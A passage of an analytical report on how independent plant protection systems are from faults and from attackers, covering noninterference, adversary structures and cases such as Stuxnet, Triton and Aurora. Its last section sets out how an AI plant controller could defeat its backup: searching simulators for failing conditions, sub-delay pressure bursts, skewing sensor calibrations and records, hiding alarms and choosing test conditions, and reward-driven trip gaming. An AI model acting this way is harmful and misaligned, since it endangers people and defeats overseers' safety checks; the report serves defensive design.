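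Drawing lots to choose which valves to inspect works only if the adversary cannot see or influence the draw before acting, and if the inspection would reveal the sabotage. It also takes time, so an adversary who needs the valve disabled for a single day will probably not be caught. If the inspector could examine all 100 valves every week, drawing lots would only make the inspection worse.

Randomness can also make an attacker's knowledge out of date. In *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, Verissimo, Correia and colleagues describe systems that repeatedly restore their components and change some parts at random each time, so that an attacker cannot use what they learned before the last recovery.

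*Customizable and Adaptive Survivability* (Hiltunen and Schlichting, 2004) explores another version. Programs request operating system services by number, and the scheme uses a secret key to renumber those services differently on each machine, so attack code written for one machine should fail on another. As with Kerckhoffs's ciphers, the scheme can be public as long as the key stays secret.

### Earlier ideas of independence under attack

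In 2000, Hiltunen, Schlichting and Ugarte gave a definition close to independence by reach. They called two protective methods independent if breaking either one gives no information that makes the other easier to break. Two encryption methods that use the same key fail this test. Hiltunen and Schlichting later explained why an assumption that is reasonable for faults may not hold for attacks. Engineers can often argue that hardware failures are fairly independent, but an intruder who succeeds on one machine will probably try the same method on the next.

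This definition covers only information that an adversary gains by breaking something. It leaves out an adversary who breaks nothing and waits for the bypass light. It also leaves out an intruder who takes over the primary channel and finds the backup's power switch there, because that intruder gains control over the backup rather than information about it. Littlewood and Strigini object that the definition addresses keeping the two methods separate but not other factors that could make them fail together too often.

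Goguen and Meseguer formalized influence mathematically in 1982 with a property called noninterference. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can affect the outputs the second later sees.

The test compares two histories. Take any sequence of actions, α, and a part of the system, v. Delete from α every action by a part that must not influence v, and call the result purge(α, v). The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every next action that v might take:

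output to v after α = output to v after purge(α, v)

Suppose an adversary alters a file on the office network, a technician calibrates the backup, and the adversary then floods the network with messages. The purged history, which leaves out the adversary's actions, contains only the calibration. If the backup would respond to the next pressure reading the same way after either history, the adversary's actions did not affect that response. Noninterference requires every possible history to match its purged version in this way.

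Nobody can try every history, so Rushby proves a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the work to checks on single steps. The engineer first groups the system states that look the same to the backup. States in the same group must produce the same outputs for the backup, and the same action taken from any of them must lead to states that also share a group. Any action by the adversary must leave the system in the group it was already in. An engineer could plausibly check these conditions for a backup with a few dozen states, but checking them for a large computer program is much harder.

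Noninterference also applies from the backup to the adversary. If nothing the backup does can affect what the adversary sees, the adversary cannot observe the backup. The bypass light violates this condition.

But complete noninterference would rule out any useful backup, because the backup must respond to pressure in the plant, and an adversary who raises that pressure influences the backup. The engineer needs a rule that allows influence through the plant and forbids it along every other path.

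Rushby calls this channel control. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, and the address takes a bypass because the network's switches have to read it. The security rule is that information may pass from the input side to the output side only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

The matching rule for a backup is that the adversary may influence it only by changing real conditions in the plant, which the backup measures with its own sensors. Rushby treats what the encryption unit and the bypass must do as a separate problem, and a backup raises a similar one. An adversary who can act only through the plant may still defeat the backup by creating some real condition, such as four-second bursts of pressure.

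### Describing the adversary

Claiming that a backup is independent of a particular adversary requires a way to describe that adversary. Teixeira and colleagues describe an adversary by how well it knows the system's mathematical model, which data it can read, and which data or equipment it can disrupt. The table shows what several attacks require.

| Attack | Knowledge of the system's model | Reading data | Altering or blocking data |
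|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Denial of service (keeping data from arriving) | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Replay (recording data and playing it back later) | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Bias injection | Limited | Not needed | Needed |
| Covert attack (one that the detector cannot notice) | Full | Needed | Needed |

The three quantities correspond roughly to predicting, observing and influencing. Teixeira and colleagues note that an adversary cannot disrupt a plant just by reading data, which agrees with the result for the adversary who can only see the bypass light.

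The replay attack shows why a backup's independence shouldn't depend on the adversary's ignorance of the plant. An attacker who understands nothing about the plant can record an hour of normal readings and play them back while the real pressure rises. In the system that Teixeira and colleagues model, the detector sits beside the controller and receives the same data, so false readings sent to the controller reach the detector too.

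Langner's point about coordinated attacks, also made in *Secure Control Systems* (Teixeira, Sou and colleagues, 2015), means that engineers need to know which parts the adversary can take over together. Cryptographers describe this with an adversary structure, which lists the sets of parts that one attacker could control at the same time.

Suppose a reactor has four protection trains, A to D, any two of which can shut it down. One contractor maintains A and B, and another maintains C and D. If at most one contractor is dishonest, the adversary structure consists of {A, B} and {C, D}. Neither contractor could block a shutdown alone, although either could cause a false one. If the plant's operator then gives C to the first contractor to save money, that contractor could disable three trains and prevent a shutdown, even though the equipment, voting rule and failure rates are unchanged.

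Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, suggest where to look for such sets. Parts may share a weakness in their design or in the software they run on. They may share a location or a section of a network that an attacker can cut off. They may also share security rules, so that a trick that works on the staff responsible for one part works on the staff responsible for all of them. The last connection is easy to miss because channels with entirely different components can still have the same administrator.

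The idea comes from work on secure computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) establishes when this is possible with perfect security. If the attacker can only read the data of the parties they control, no two sets of parties that the attacker could control may together include every party. If the attacker can also make those parties misbehave, no three such sets may together include every party.

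The advantage over counting compromised parts is clearest with online services. Cachin (2004), in *Distributing Trust on the Internet*, says that hardware faults are no longer the main cause of these services' outages, and blames fragile software and how easily attackers can abuse it. A common design runs the service on several servers so that it keeps working when an attacker takes over some of them. Verissimo and colleagues give the usual rule as 3f + 1 servers to withstand f intrusions, so 16 servers can withstand intrusions into any five of them.

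Suppose the 16 servers are spread over four sites and use four operating systems, with one server for each combination. An attacker who gains control of one whole site and knows a flaw in one operating system controls seven servers, two more than the counting rule permits. But those seven can only be the four servers at one site and the three elsewhere that run one operating system. Any three sets of this kind contain at most 15 of the 16 servers, so they meet Hirt and Maurer's stricter condition.

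A shutdown system has the simpler requirement that enough working trains must remain to trip the plant, whichever set in the structure an adversary corrupts. Hirt and Maurer's theorem doesn't apply directly to shutdown systems, but the practice of listing the sets an adversary could corrupt does.

### Why neither kind of independence guarantees the other

The Internet's root name servers, which computers consult to turn names into addresses, were independent with respect to local accidents but not with respect to an attacker who could reach them all. Littlewood and Strigini describe them as 13 parallel servers, any one of which should be able to keep the service going. Because the servers were in different places, a fire or flood at one site would have had almost no effect on the others, and separate local accidents were very unlikely to disable all 13. A 2001 magazine article called the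 servers extremely secure, partly for this reason, but attackers later struck them repeatedly.

Distance gave much less protection against these attackers than against accidents. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, attackers can take over computers around the world and direct their traffic at all the servers, so an attack that can disable one is more likely to disable them all. An attacker who found a hidden way into software that every server used could also break into all 13 with little extra effort. If an intruder could spread false data to the other servers by corrupting just one, adding servers would only give intruders more servers to attack.

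A backup can also be independent by reach but not by fault source. Suppose a plant's controller and its backup pressure switch run on the same battery, and the switch needs that power to act. The suspected adversary, an intruder on the plant's network, can raise the pressure but cannot touch the switch, drain the battery or learn the battery's condition. If the switch works at every pressure whenever it has power, the intruder can only attack at random and hope the battery is dead. The backup is therefore independent of this intruder, with ε = 0. But a cracked battery cell would disable both the controller and the backup, so the plant still needs a second battery.

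## What have attacks on protection systems shown?

The attacks on the root name servers could disrupt a service but not break machinery. Other attackers have targeted the equipment that protects machines from damage. Investigators have reconstructed a few of these attacks in enough detail to examine both kinds of independence, from faults and from an adversary.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges' own protection

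Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The version researchers found in 2010 changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. An earlier version attacked the system that protected the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs that attack from the code and from footage of the plant.

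The centrifuges broke down so often that Iran designed the protection system to keep the process running around the broken ones. Three fast valves on each centrifuge could isolate it from its neighbours when it began to vibrate. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, the valves had to close within milliseconds because the pulse from one crash could otherwise travel down the line and destroy more machines. Isolating several centrifuges could raise the gas pressure in the rest, so Iran gave each group an exhaust valve and a small pressure controller that opened the valve when the pressure passed a limit.

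This arrangement seems to have had considerable independence against ordinary faults. Separate controllers of a different model ran the centrifuge motors, so a fault in the motor controls would not necessarily have affected the protection. The plant arranged its centrifuges in cascades of 164, each divided into 15 groups. A pressure sensor that drifted in one group would have misled only that group's controller.

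These divisions gave little protection against an attacker who took over the main protection controllers, each of which served up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The early version of Stuxnet could reach these controllers through the computers that engineers used to program them. It then controlled everything that passed between the legitimate program and the plant. During an attack, it looped 21 seconds of recorded normal readings, so the control-room screens and any software alarms showed a healthy process. The legitimate program kept running on the false readings, but its commands had no effect.

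Stuxnet closed isolation valves so that gas could enter a cascade but not leave it. The Institute counts 330 valves on 110 centrifuges, about two-thirds of a cascade. The small pressure controllers should have opened the exhaust valves as the pressure rose. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers used a data link from the main controllers to make the small ones treat any pressure as normal. If he is right, a fault in one pressure controller would have left the others largely unaffected, but an attacker could reach all of them through the main controllers.

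The protection failed all three parts of the criterion. The malware observed the process to decide when to start and stop, and it influenced both the valves and the readings. The attackers could also predict how the protection would respond, because they had studied it closely. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), they had to build a working copy of a cascade and run it with real uranium hexafluoride, the gas the plant enriched. That put them in much the same position as the attacker in the million-condition example who has copies of both channels.

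The attack also shows that a false trip is not always the safer outcome. Isolating one vibrating centrifuge protects the others, but isolating 110 healthy ones raises the pressure in those that remain. The attackers used the protective valves to raise the pressure, then prevented the exhaust valves from relieving it. A designer who checks only whether a backup will act when needed could miss the harm it can do by acting unnecessarily.

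It is unclear how much damage the attack did. Langner says there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at Natanz described in the IAEA's 2009 reports could have had another cause. He thinks the attackers wanted to strain the centrifuges so that they would break early, because the sudden loss of hundreds would have exposed the operation. The code is good evidence that the attackers could defeat the protection, but not that they destroyed anything by doing so.

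The later version did not interfere with the protection system. If centrifuges broke when their speed changed, the isolation valves would still have closed and the exhaust valves relieved the pressure. Langner points out that a small piece of the earlier code could have disabled this protection, and he takes its omission as further evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe. Because the attackers had probably chosen not to disable the protection, an engineer who saw the valves working correctly during the later attack might have wrongly concluded that it was independent of them.

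### Triton and the engineering workstation

In refineries and chemical works, engineers usually call the separate safety system a safety instrumented system. Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues (2023) explain in *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* that ordinary control systems once performed the safety functions too. In the early 2000s, an international standard, IEC 61511, called for separating the two. With that separation, the safety system should keep working if a control computer fails.

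In 2017 the security company FireEye described an attack on a protection system at a plant it did not name. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which run three processors in parallel and vote on the output. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the attacker gained remote access to the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to program the safety controllers, and then used malware called Triton to try to reprogram them.

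Triplication doesn't help much here, because an attacker who takes over the workstation can load the same malicious program into all three processors, which will then agree with each other. If the attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of doing this before a demand, the chance of failure is at least 1 in 100, however rarely the processors fail by themselves. A fourth processor programmed from the same workstation would not change this. In an adversary structure, which lists the sets of components an attacker can compromise together, all the processors belong to the same set.

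The attack ended in a safe shutdown. Investigators found that some controllers had stopped the process after a check on the program code in their redundant processing units. FireEye, as quoted by Security Affairs, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2017) reported that the attack did no serious harm.

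Redundancy designed for faults gave some protection in the Triton attack. Comparing the redundant units exposed a discrepancy, and the controllers responded by shutting the plant down. But an attacker can learn from such a mistake, and a malicious program that passed the check might not have caused a shutdown. Triton is therefore strong evidence that an attacker could reach the safety system, but it only weakly suggests that the system could withstand an attack.

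FireEye later found the same group at a second facility. The intruders had been in that facility's networks for almost a year before they gained access to the safety system's engineering workstation, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. That would have given them time to study the plant and make many attempts.

Trend Micro calls Triton the first malware to deliberately target systems that prevent life-threatening accidents. The early version of Stuxnet had attacked a protection system about ten years earlier, but that system mainly protected the centrifuges and the enrichment process.

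### The same weakness in security tests

Researchers have also found similar routes into safety systems. In 2020 a consortium of oil and gas companies, working with the US Department of Homeland Security, examined the security of safety instruments, such as pressure sensors, and the software that manages them. *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) presents the results. According to the report's summary, reproduced in the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*, the recurring findings point to "a pervasive industry-wide security problem in safety systems".

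Tinnel and Lindqvist also contributed to the paper by Ellis and colleagues, which describes one of the main findings. The safety system permanently trusted its engineering workstation, and the evaluators found they could put malware on that workstation through poorly protected add-on software from instrument vendors. They could then make potentially catastrophic changes to the instruments' settings without anyone noticing. Such a change could have the same effect as raising the pressure limit from 160 bar to 200.

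Ellis and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge redundancy and independence differently for security than for general dependability. Plant owners often buy the same product for the primary and the backup because this makes the system cheaper to design and maintain, but both then have the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who corrupts a software update for that product can compromise every copy, even those in different buildings and under different management. In the earlier example of four protection trains, dividing the maintenance between two contractors would achieve little if both installed the same corrupted update.

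Safety engineers already know part of this lesson, which is that identical products can contain the same defect. The finding about the workstation adds that different products can be exposed to the same intruder. A plant might buy pressure sensors from one maker and temperature sensors from another, so that a single design error is unlikely to affect both. If engineers adjust both from one workstation, an intruder there may be able to disable both without finding a shared defect.

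The same consortium compared two ways of sending configuration changes to instruments, one through the safety system and the other through a multiplexer, a device that connects many instruments to one management computer. Tinnel and Cochrane (2021) report in *Getting to the HART of the Matter* that the route through the safety system can protect better against unauthorised changes, but only if the safety system's security controls are used. Two plants with the same parts and wiring could therefore differ in what an intruder can reach, depending on whether they use those controls.

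Ellis and colleagues recommend, among other measures, giving each device a separate lock that blocks unauthorised changes and that no compromised part of the main system can bypass. Some, but not all, industrial devices already have a physical lock of this kind. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, whose rules require independence between systems, commissioned *ICT Security and Independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2021), a report on how this independence relates to computer security.

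These tests complement the recorded attacks because the researchers didn't have to wait for an attacker to make a mistake. However, the researchers had permission to work on the equipment, so their results show what an intruder could do with that access but are weaker evidence of how many intruders would get it.

### Attacks on protective relays

In an electricity network, a protective relay measures current and voltage and disconnects equipment, such as a generator, when it detects a dangerous condition. The relay is a separate device, so a worn bearing or an engine fault in the generator should not stop it from working.

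In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory attacked such a relay in the Aurora Generator Test. According to Ellis and colleagues, the relay repeatedly disconnected a 27-ton diesel generator and reconnected it out of step with the grid, until the generator was unusable. A generator's voltage has to rise and fall in time with the grid's when the two are connected, or the connection puts a severe strain on the machine.

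The influence part of the criterion failed most plainly, since the attackers controlled the relay. The prediction part seems to have failed too. Engineers usually set generator protection to wait briefly before it acts, so that harmless disturbances don't cause a trip, and the usual explanation of Aurora is that the damaging reconnections fell within that delay. The pressure trip that waits five seconds has the same weakness, though its delay is much longer. The test proved that an attack through a relay could wreck a large machine, but it did not show how difficult the attack would be for an outsider, because the researchers had arranged their own access.

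Attackers tried to disable relays in a real network in December 2016, when they cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by opening circuit breakers at a substation. Their malware also contained a component meant to stop protective relays from responding. The security company Dragos later argued that the blackout was only the first step, and that the attackers expected the operators to restore the power quickly by hand without knowing that the relays no longer protected the equipment. The relay component appears to have failed, and the expected damage did not happen.

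Dragos inferred this plan from the malware and the order of events, so it could be wrong about the attackers' intentions. If it is right, the plan resembles the "stealthy" attack that Gashi and colleagues describe, except that their attacker has to wait for an accident. In Kyiv, the attackers could expect a demand within hours because operators normally try to restore power after a blackout, but they had to predict what the operators would do as well as how the relays would behave.

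### A display that a worm could not reach

In the best-known case of a backup that held, the attack was not aimed at the plant. On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected the network at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. According to an NRC information notice (2003), the worm sent copies of itself to random addresses and produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate.

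The safety parameter display system, a computer display of important reactor conditions, went down at 4:50 in the afternoon and stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer went down at 5:13 and was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes, so the operators had neither for nearly four and a half hours. The NRC acknowledged that this burdened them, but did not consider the event significant because the plant's control and protection functions still worked.

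*US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that the display also had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect. Neither the NRC's notice nor the press release that the NRC (2003) issued a few days later mentions this backup, so the claim depends on Poulsen's reporting. It is plausible, because a worm that spreads between database servers cannot infect an analogue instrument. According to the press release, NRC rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have only outgoing communication.

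The firewall was a less reliable barrier. It would have blocked the worm, but a consultant's connection to the company's network bypassed it. The NRC had warned plants about such connections in February 2002, but the company's information technology staff handled the warning without telling the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know about a software update, released six months before the infection, that would have stopped the worm. A reviewer who relied on the network plan could have concluded that there was no route into the plant, whereas the analogue backup did not depend on there being no route.

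Edward Markey, a member of Congress, disputed the claim that losing the two systems did not affect safety. An NRC spokesman quoted by CBS News said that operators use the systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that they do not formally count as safety equipment. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Markey (2003) asked whether the display existed because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where monitoring equipment had failed. Davis-Besse had no fuel in its reactor when the worm arrived, and Markey also asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running.

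Markey's letter gives no evidence that the analogue backup would have failed in a running plant, but his questions identify what the incident did not test. No accident occurred that required operators to use the backup, and nobody was trying to defeat it. Slammer was not able to find a second route, falsify a sensor or time its attack to maintenance. The case supports the narrow claim that the backup was out of reach of software spreading through the plant's network, but it is much weaker evidence that the backup would withstand an adversary with help inside the plant.

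### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Only a few attacks are known, and luck played a large part in their discovery. In 2007 somebody submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Symantec later dated its development to November 2005 or before. Langner thinks researchers might never have identified it without the later version, which was much easier to notice. Triton was discovered after it shut down a plant.

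Attackers also try to make damage look like ordinary failure. The analysis quoted by Schneier on Security estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, partly by disguising the damage as reliability problems. A plant that replaced broken centrifuges every week might have had no reason to suspect an attack.

Suppose half of all attacks on protection systems are conspicuous and half are disguised, and investigators discover 90 per cent of the conspicuous ones but only 10 per cent of the disguised ones. They will find half of all attacks, and 90 per cent of those they find will be conspicuous. Anyone who judged from the known cases would think attacks were rarer and attackers clumsier than they are. Nobody can correct the record for this bias, because the real percentages are unknown.

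People can also mistake a fault for an attack. In August 2006, operators shut down a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama after it lost both recirculation pumps. Two members of Congress later argued that nobody could rule out an outside attack until the excessive traffic on the plant's network was explained, as The Register (2007) reported in May. They had no evidence of an attack, but a flood of data from a faulty device can look the same to operators as one from an intruder. In a letter that July, the NRC (2007) attributed the loss of the pumps to a control system failure.

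The cases also provide little evidence about reactors in particular. Natanz is a uranium enrichment plant, and the systems lost at Davis-Besse were displays. Triton is relevant because, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the nuclear industry uses safety controllers of the type it attacked, but a nuclear plant may restrict access to them more tightly. The attacks and the experiment took place between about 2007 and 2017, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers try this today.

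One well-documented case is still enough to support the narrower conclusion that attackers can reach protection that looks independent when engineers consider only faults. Triton is probably the clearest such case. The cases also suggest that a reviewer should look first at the computers engineers use to program the protection, though they cannot be used to estimate ε. The attackers used those computers in both Stuxnet and Triton, and a reviewer who examined only the channels could have left them out.

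## What changes when the AI running the plant is the adversary?

The attackers behind Stuxnet and Triton had to break in before they could interfere with the protection systems, but an AI that runs a plant already has access. It operates the pumps and valves, receives the readings, and may help decide when engineers test the backup. If the AI is also the suspected adversary, the usual calculation of how often two channels fail together is no longer valid.

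### Why a reliable primary channel no longer helps

In the million-condition example, each channel fails under 1,000 conditions, but an accident defeats both only once in a million demands. The primary channel handles 999 of every 1,000 conditions, and the backup is needed only for the rest.

An AI that misbehaves at will need not cope with any of them. Call the AI channel A and the backup channel B. The AI can make its own failure probability, θA(x), equal to 1 in whatever condition it selects, so the earlier formula for a chosen condition becomes:

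P(both fail) = the largest value of θB(x), over every x that the AI can create

The AI's reliability no longer enters the calculation. Even if the AI acted in a condition picked at random, the backup would fail once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times the figure for accidents. If the AI picks one of the 1,000 conditions that defeat the backup, the backup fails every time. Making the AI ten times more reliable in ordinary service improves neither figure.

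Improving the backup helps less against an adversarial AI than against accidental faults. Suppose engineers cut the number of conditions that defeat the backup from 1,000 to 100. Accidental failures become ten times rarer, but the AI still needs only one condition. If it can try conditions on an accurate simulator, it will find one that works after about 10,000 tries on average instead of about 1,000. At one try per second, the search takes less than three hours instead of 17 minutes. Plant simulators already exist for training operators, and according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, two companies are now building AI into them.

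Engineers may achieve more by limiting the conditions that the AI can create. If the 1,000 dangerous conditions are scattered at random among the million, an AI that can create 1,000 conditions has a 63 per cent chance of being able to create at least one that is dangerous. If it can create only 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Real failures are probably not scattered at random, since a backup is more likely to fail in extreme conditions. Engineers should therefore start by preventing the AI from creating extreme conditions.

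An AI can be an adversary in this sense without malice. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), which concerns AI controllers in mobile phone networks, includes among its adversaries a controller compromised by an intruder, a poisoned model, and a model whose training objective somebody else shaped. Training could also produce adversarial behaviour by accident. Suppose developers reward a controller for output and penalise every trip. If the backup has the five-second delay described earlier, the controller may learn that four-second bursts above the pressure limit raise output without incurring a penalty.

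### Routes to the backup's inputs

The AI's most direct way to defeat the backup is through the plant it controls. A backup that trips only on high pressure will not respond if the AI cuts the cooling and vents gas at the same time, so that the vessel overheats at normal pressure. An accident might never produce that combination, so a designer working from a list of accidents might never have considered it.

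An AI could also prevent a trip by corrupting the sensors' calibration. If a pressure sensor reads 5 per cent low, a trip set at 160 bar will not act until the true pressure is about 168 bar. With two-out-of-four voting, the AI has to mislead three of the four sensors. That is hard to do by tampering with each sensor's wiring, but much easier if the AI advises technicians on how to recalibrate all four. If every sensor is wrong by the same amount, comparing them with each other will not reveal the error.

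Plants have begun to use AI for related work. Verdantix's *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that AI at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania flagged badly calibrated sensors before they caused costly power reductions. This does not mean that the AI can change a calibration, but if technicians came to rely on such a tool, a sensor it missed might stay miscalibrated for a long time.

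Displays and alarms matter when the backup is a person, because an operator who has to press a shutdown button can respond only to what the screens show. The display is in effect one of the backup's sensors, and an AI that controls it can leave out a warning or bury it among many trivial ones. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experiment in which software turned raw sensor values into text and the language model GPT-4o advised operators in ordinary language. The model correctly flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, but an operator who read only its advice could not know what it had omitted.

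An AI that plans maintenance decides when the bypass light comes on, so it doesn't have to watch for the light. If it also selects the conditions for testing the backup, it can choose only those that the backup handles correctly. Engineers could then run 46,000 successful tests, the number run for Sizewell B's computer-based system, and learn nothing about the conditions that the AI avoided.

The slowest route is to alter the records and models that engineers use to set trip points. Suppose a vessel can withstand 175 bar. The sensor may read up to 10 bar low, and the pressure may rise another 5 bar after a trip, so the engineers set the trip at 160. If an AI has altered the calibration records to show a sensor error of at most 4 bar, they will set it at 166, and the true pressure could reach 181 bar. The engineers would enter the wrong limit themselves, perhaps months before the backup is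 needed, without the AI ever touching the backup.

In several of these cases, the controller and its checker rely on the same measurements or records. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines electricity networks in which a language model proposes an action and a safety program decides whether to allow it. If both use the same corrupted information, the program will approve an unsafe action for the same reason the model proposed it.

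### How the AI resembles an insider

Nuclear security already has a category, insiders, for adversaries with a legitimate place in the plant. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020) applies to any type of nuclear facility, including power plants, and describes the advantages insiders have in access, authority and knowledge. Their access can include remote use of the plant's computers, though the guide says operators should not permit this for systems relevant to safety. Insiders may also have the authority to direct other employees, and may know enough to bypass or defeat the plant's protection.

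An AI controller could have all three. It has continuous access to the controls, its commands are normal operations, and its developers may have given it the plant's manuals for its job. The IAEA's 2008 edition, which the current guide replaces, adds that insiders have more opportunities to select the most vulnerable target. In the formula above, selecting that target means finding the x with the largest θB(x).

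According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, insiders have their colleagues' trust and may also spend months or years planning. An AI that has run a plant for five years could have observed 60 monthly tests of the backup.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A human insider can walk into the equipment room and turn a key, whereas an AI has to persuade or instruct somebody else to do it. But a plant can run many copies of one AI. This undermines the common precaution against insiders of requiring two people to agree to a sensitive action, because two copies of the same model may not judge independently. The Nautilus Institute warns that protection is especially difficult when several insiders conspire. Copies of a model might fail together without conspiring, since identical programs tend to make the same mistake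 when given the same information.

An insider may also do harm unknowingly. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* quotes a definition that covers people who use their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm their organisation. An AI that follows a forged instruction from outside would fit that description.

### The influence that engineers cannot remove

Engineers can try to keep an intruder out of the plant, but they can't keep out an AI whose job is to operate it. The backup must respond to the plant's state, which the AI changes, so the AI will always have some influence over the backup.

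The criterion therefore has to follow the channel-control rule, which lets the AI influence the backup only through real conditions in the plant. Let x be the state of the plant, h(x) the backup's measurement of it, and g(h(x)) the backup's response, which is either to trip or to do nothing. The AI may change x, but it must not be able to change h (by altering a sensor or its calibration) or g (by altering the trip limit or disabling the logic).

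This rule is necessary but not sufficient. The designer also has to show that, for every dangerous state the AI can create, g(h(x)) is a trip and comes early enough. The table shows why, using the trip with the five-second delay and a limit of 160 bar.

| What the AI does | Reading | Does the backup trip? | What the backup needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the pressure at 170 bar | 170 bar | Yes | Enough speed and power to bring the pressure down |
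| Holds the pressure at 170 bar and falsifies the reading | 150 bar | No | A measurement that the AI cannot alter |
| Raises the pressure to 170 bar for four seconds at a time | 170 bar during each burst | No | A rule that also responds to short bursts |

Both failures are attacks, but only one involves a false reading. Al-Eryani similarly distinguishes an adversary who corrupts measurements from one who causes a real condition and reports it truthfully. In a phone network, the second adversary might place handsets where reception is poor and let them report it. Encryption and digital signatures cannot expose this attack because every message is authentic and every number is correct.

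Al-Eryani argues that a runtime monitor can contain the truthful adversary. The monitor is a simple device that watches an untrusted controller and hands control to a safe fallback when the plant approaches a limit. It can contain this adversary because it still receives true measurements of the plant's state. The burst attack doesn't contradict this argument, because it exploits a badly designed rule rather than a faulty measurement.

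Containment also requires a fallback with more power over the plant than the controller it replaces. Otherwise, the fallback may be unable to undo what the controller did. It must also take over while recovery is still possible. Suppose the backup trips when the pressure reaches 160 bar and needs three seconds to stop the rise. If the worst accident raises the pressure by 2 bar per second, the pressure peaks at 166 bar, below the vessel's limit of 175. If the AI can raise it by 8 bar per second, the peak is 184 bar. The engineers would have to lower the trip point to 151 bar or fit a valve that physically cannot open so fast.

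An AI can sometimes influence a measurement by changing the state of the plant. For example, a gauge can infer the water level in a tank from the pressure at the bottom, which depends on the weight of the water above. Suppose engineers calibrated the gauge for cold water, and the AI heats the water to 250°C. Water at that temperature weighs about a fifth less, so a 10-metre column reads as only about 8 metres, and a trip set at 9 metres will not act. The AI has only heated the water, but this changed the relation between the level and the reading, so under the criterion the AI has influenced the measurement. The designer could correct the reading for temperature, using a thermometer that the AI cannot alter, or use a float that works at any density the water can have.

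Even if a backup meets the criterion, the AI can still cause a trip at any time by pushing the plant to the limit. Al-Eryani accepts this for runtime monitors too. At one plant, this may only mean lost production, but it would be more serious if one AI ran many plants and tripped them together. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes a possible future in which staff in a distant control room monitor several small reactors at once to reduce costs. If an AI took over that work, a grid that depended on those reactors would need enough reserve to cover the loss of all of them at once.

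### How far AI runs plants in late 2026

AI has controlled the power of a real fission reactor, but within narrow limits. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* announced an experiment on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho sent commands through a cloud service in Virginia to move an auxiliary control rod. The team began with a conventional control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The system corrected small fluctuations to hold the power steady without anyone moving the rods by hand.

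The reactor's own safety system could override the AI throughout. Idaho National Laboratory says the approach fits the NRC's requirements because the AI works alongside the safety controls and does not replace them, but this is the laboratory's view, not an NRC ruling. The NRC's General Design Criterion 24, which limits the connections between protection and control systems, makes no exception for AI controllers. The IAEA also advises against remote access to systems relevant to safety. For any commercial version, this raises the question of whether a rod that adjusts the power counts as such a system.

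Fusion researchers have given AI faster decisions to make. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that software from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University passed five experiments on a real fusion machine. The hot gas in some of these machines can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second. No human operator could respond that quickly, so any backup would have to be automatic.

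Other work is at an earlier stage. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a small language model trained for reactor control and tested in a simulator.

The best-documented uses of AI in commercial nuclear plants are advisory. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes the August launch of NIVA, an assistant that helps staff search a plant's documents. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the 94 American reactors have been offered AI tools this year and that most have accepted. An assistant like NIVA doesn't control the reactor, but it may influence what staff believe about the plant and its procedures.

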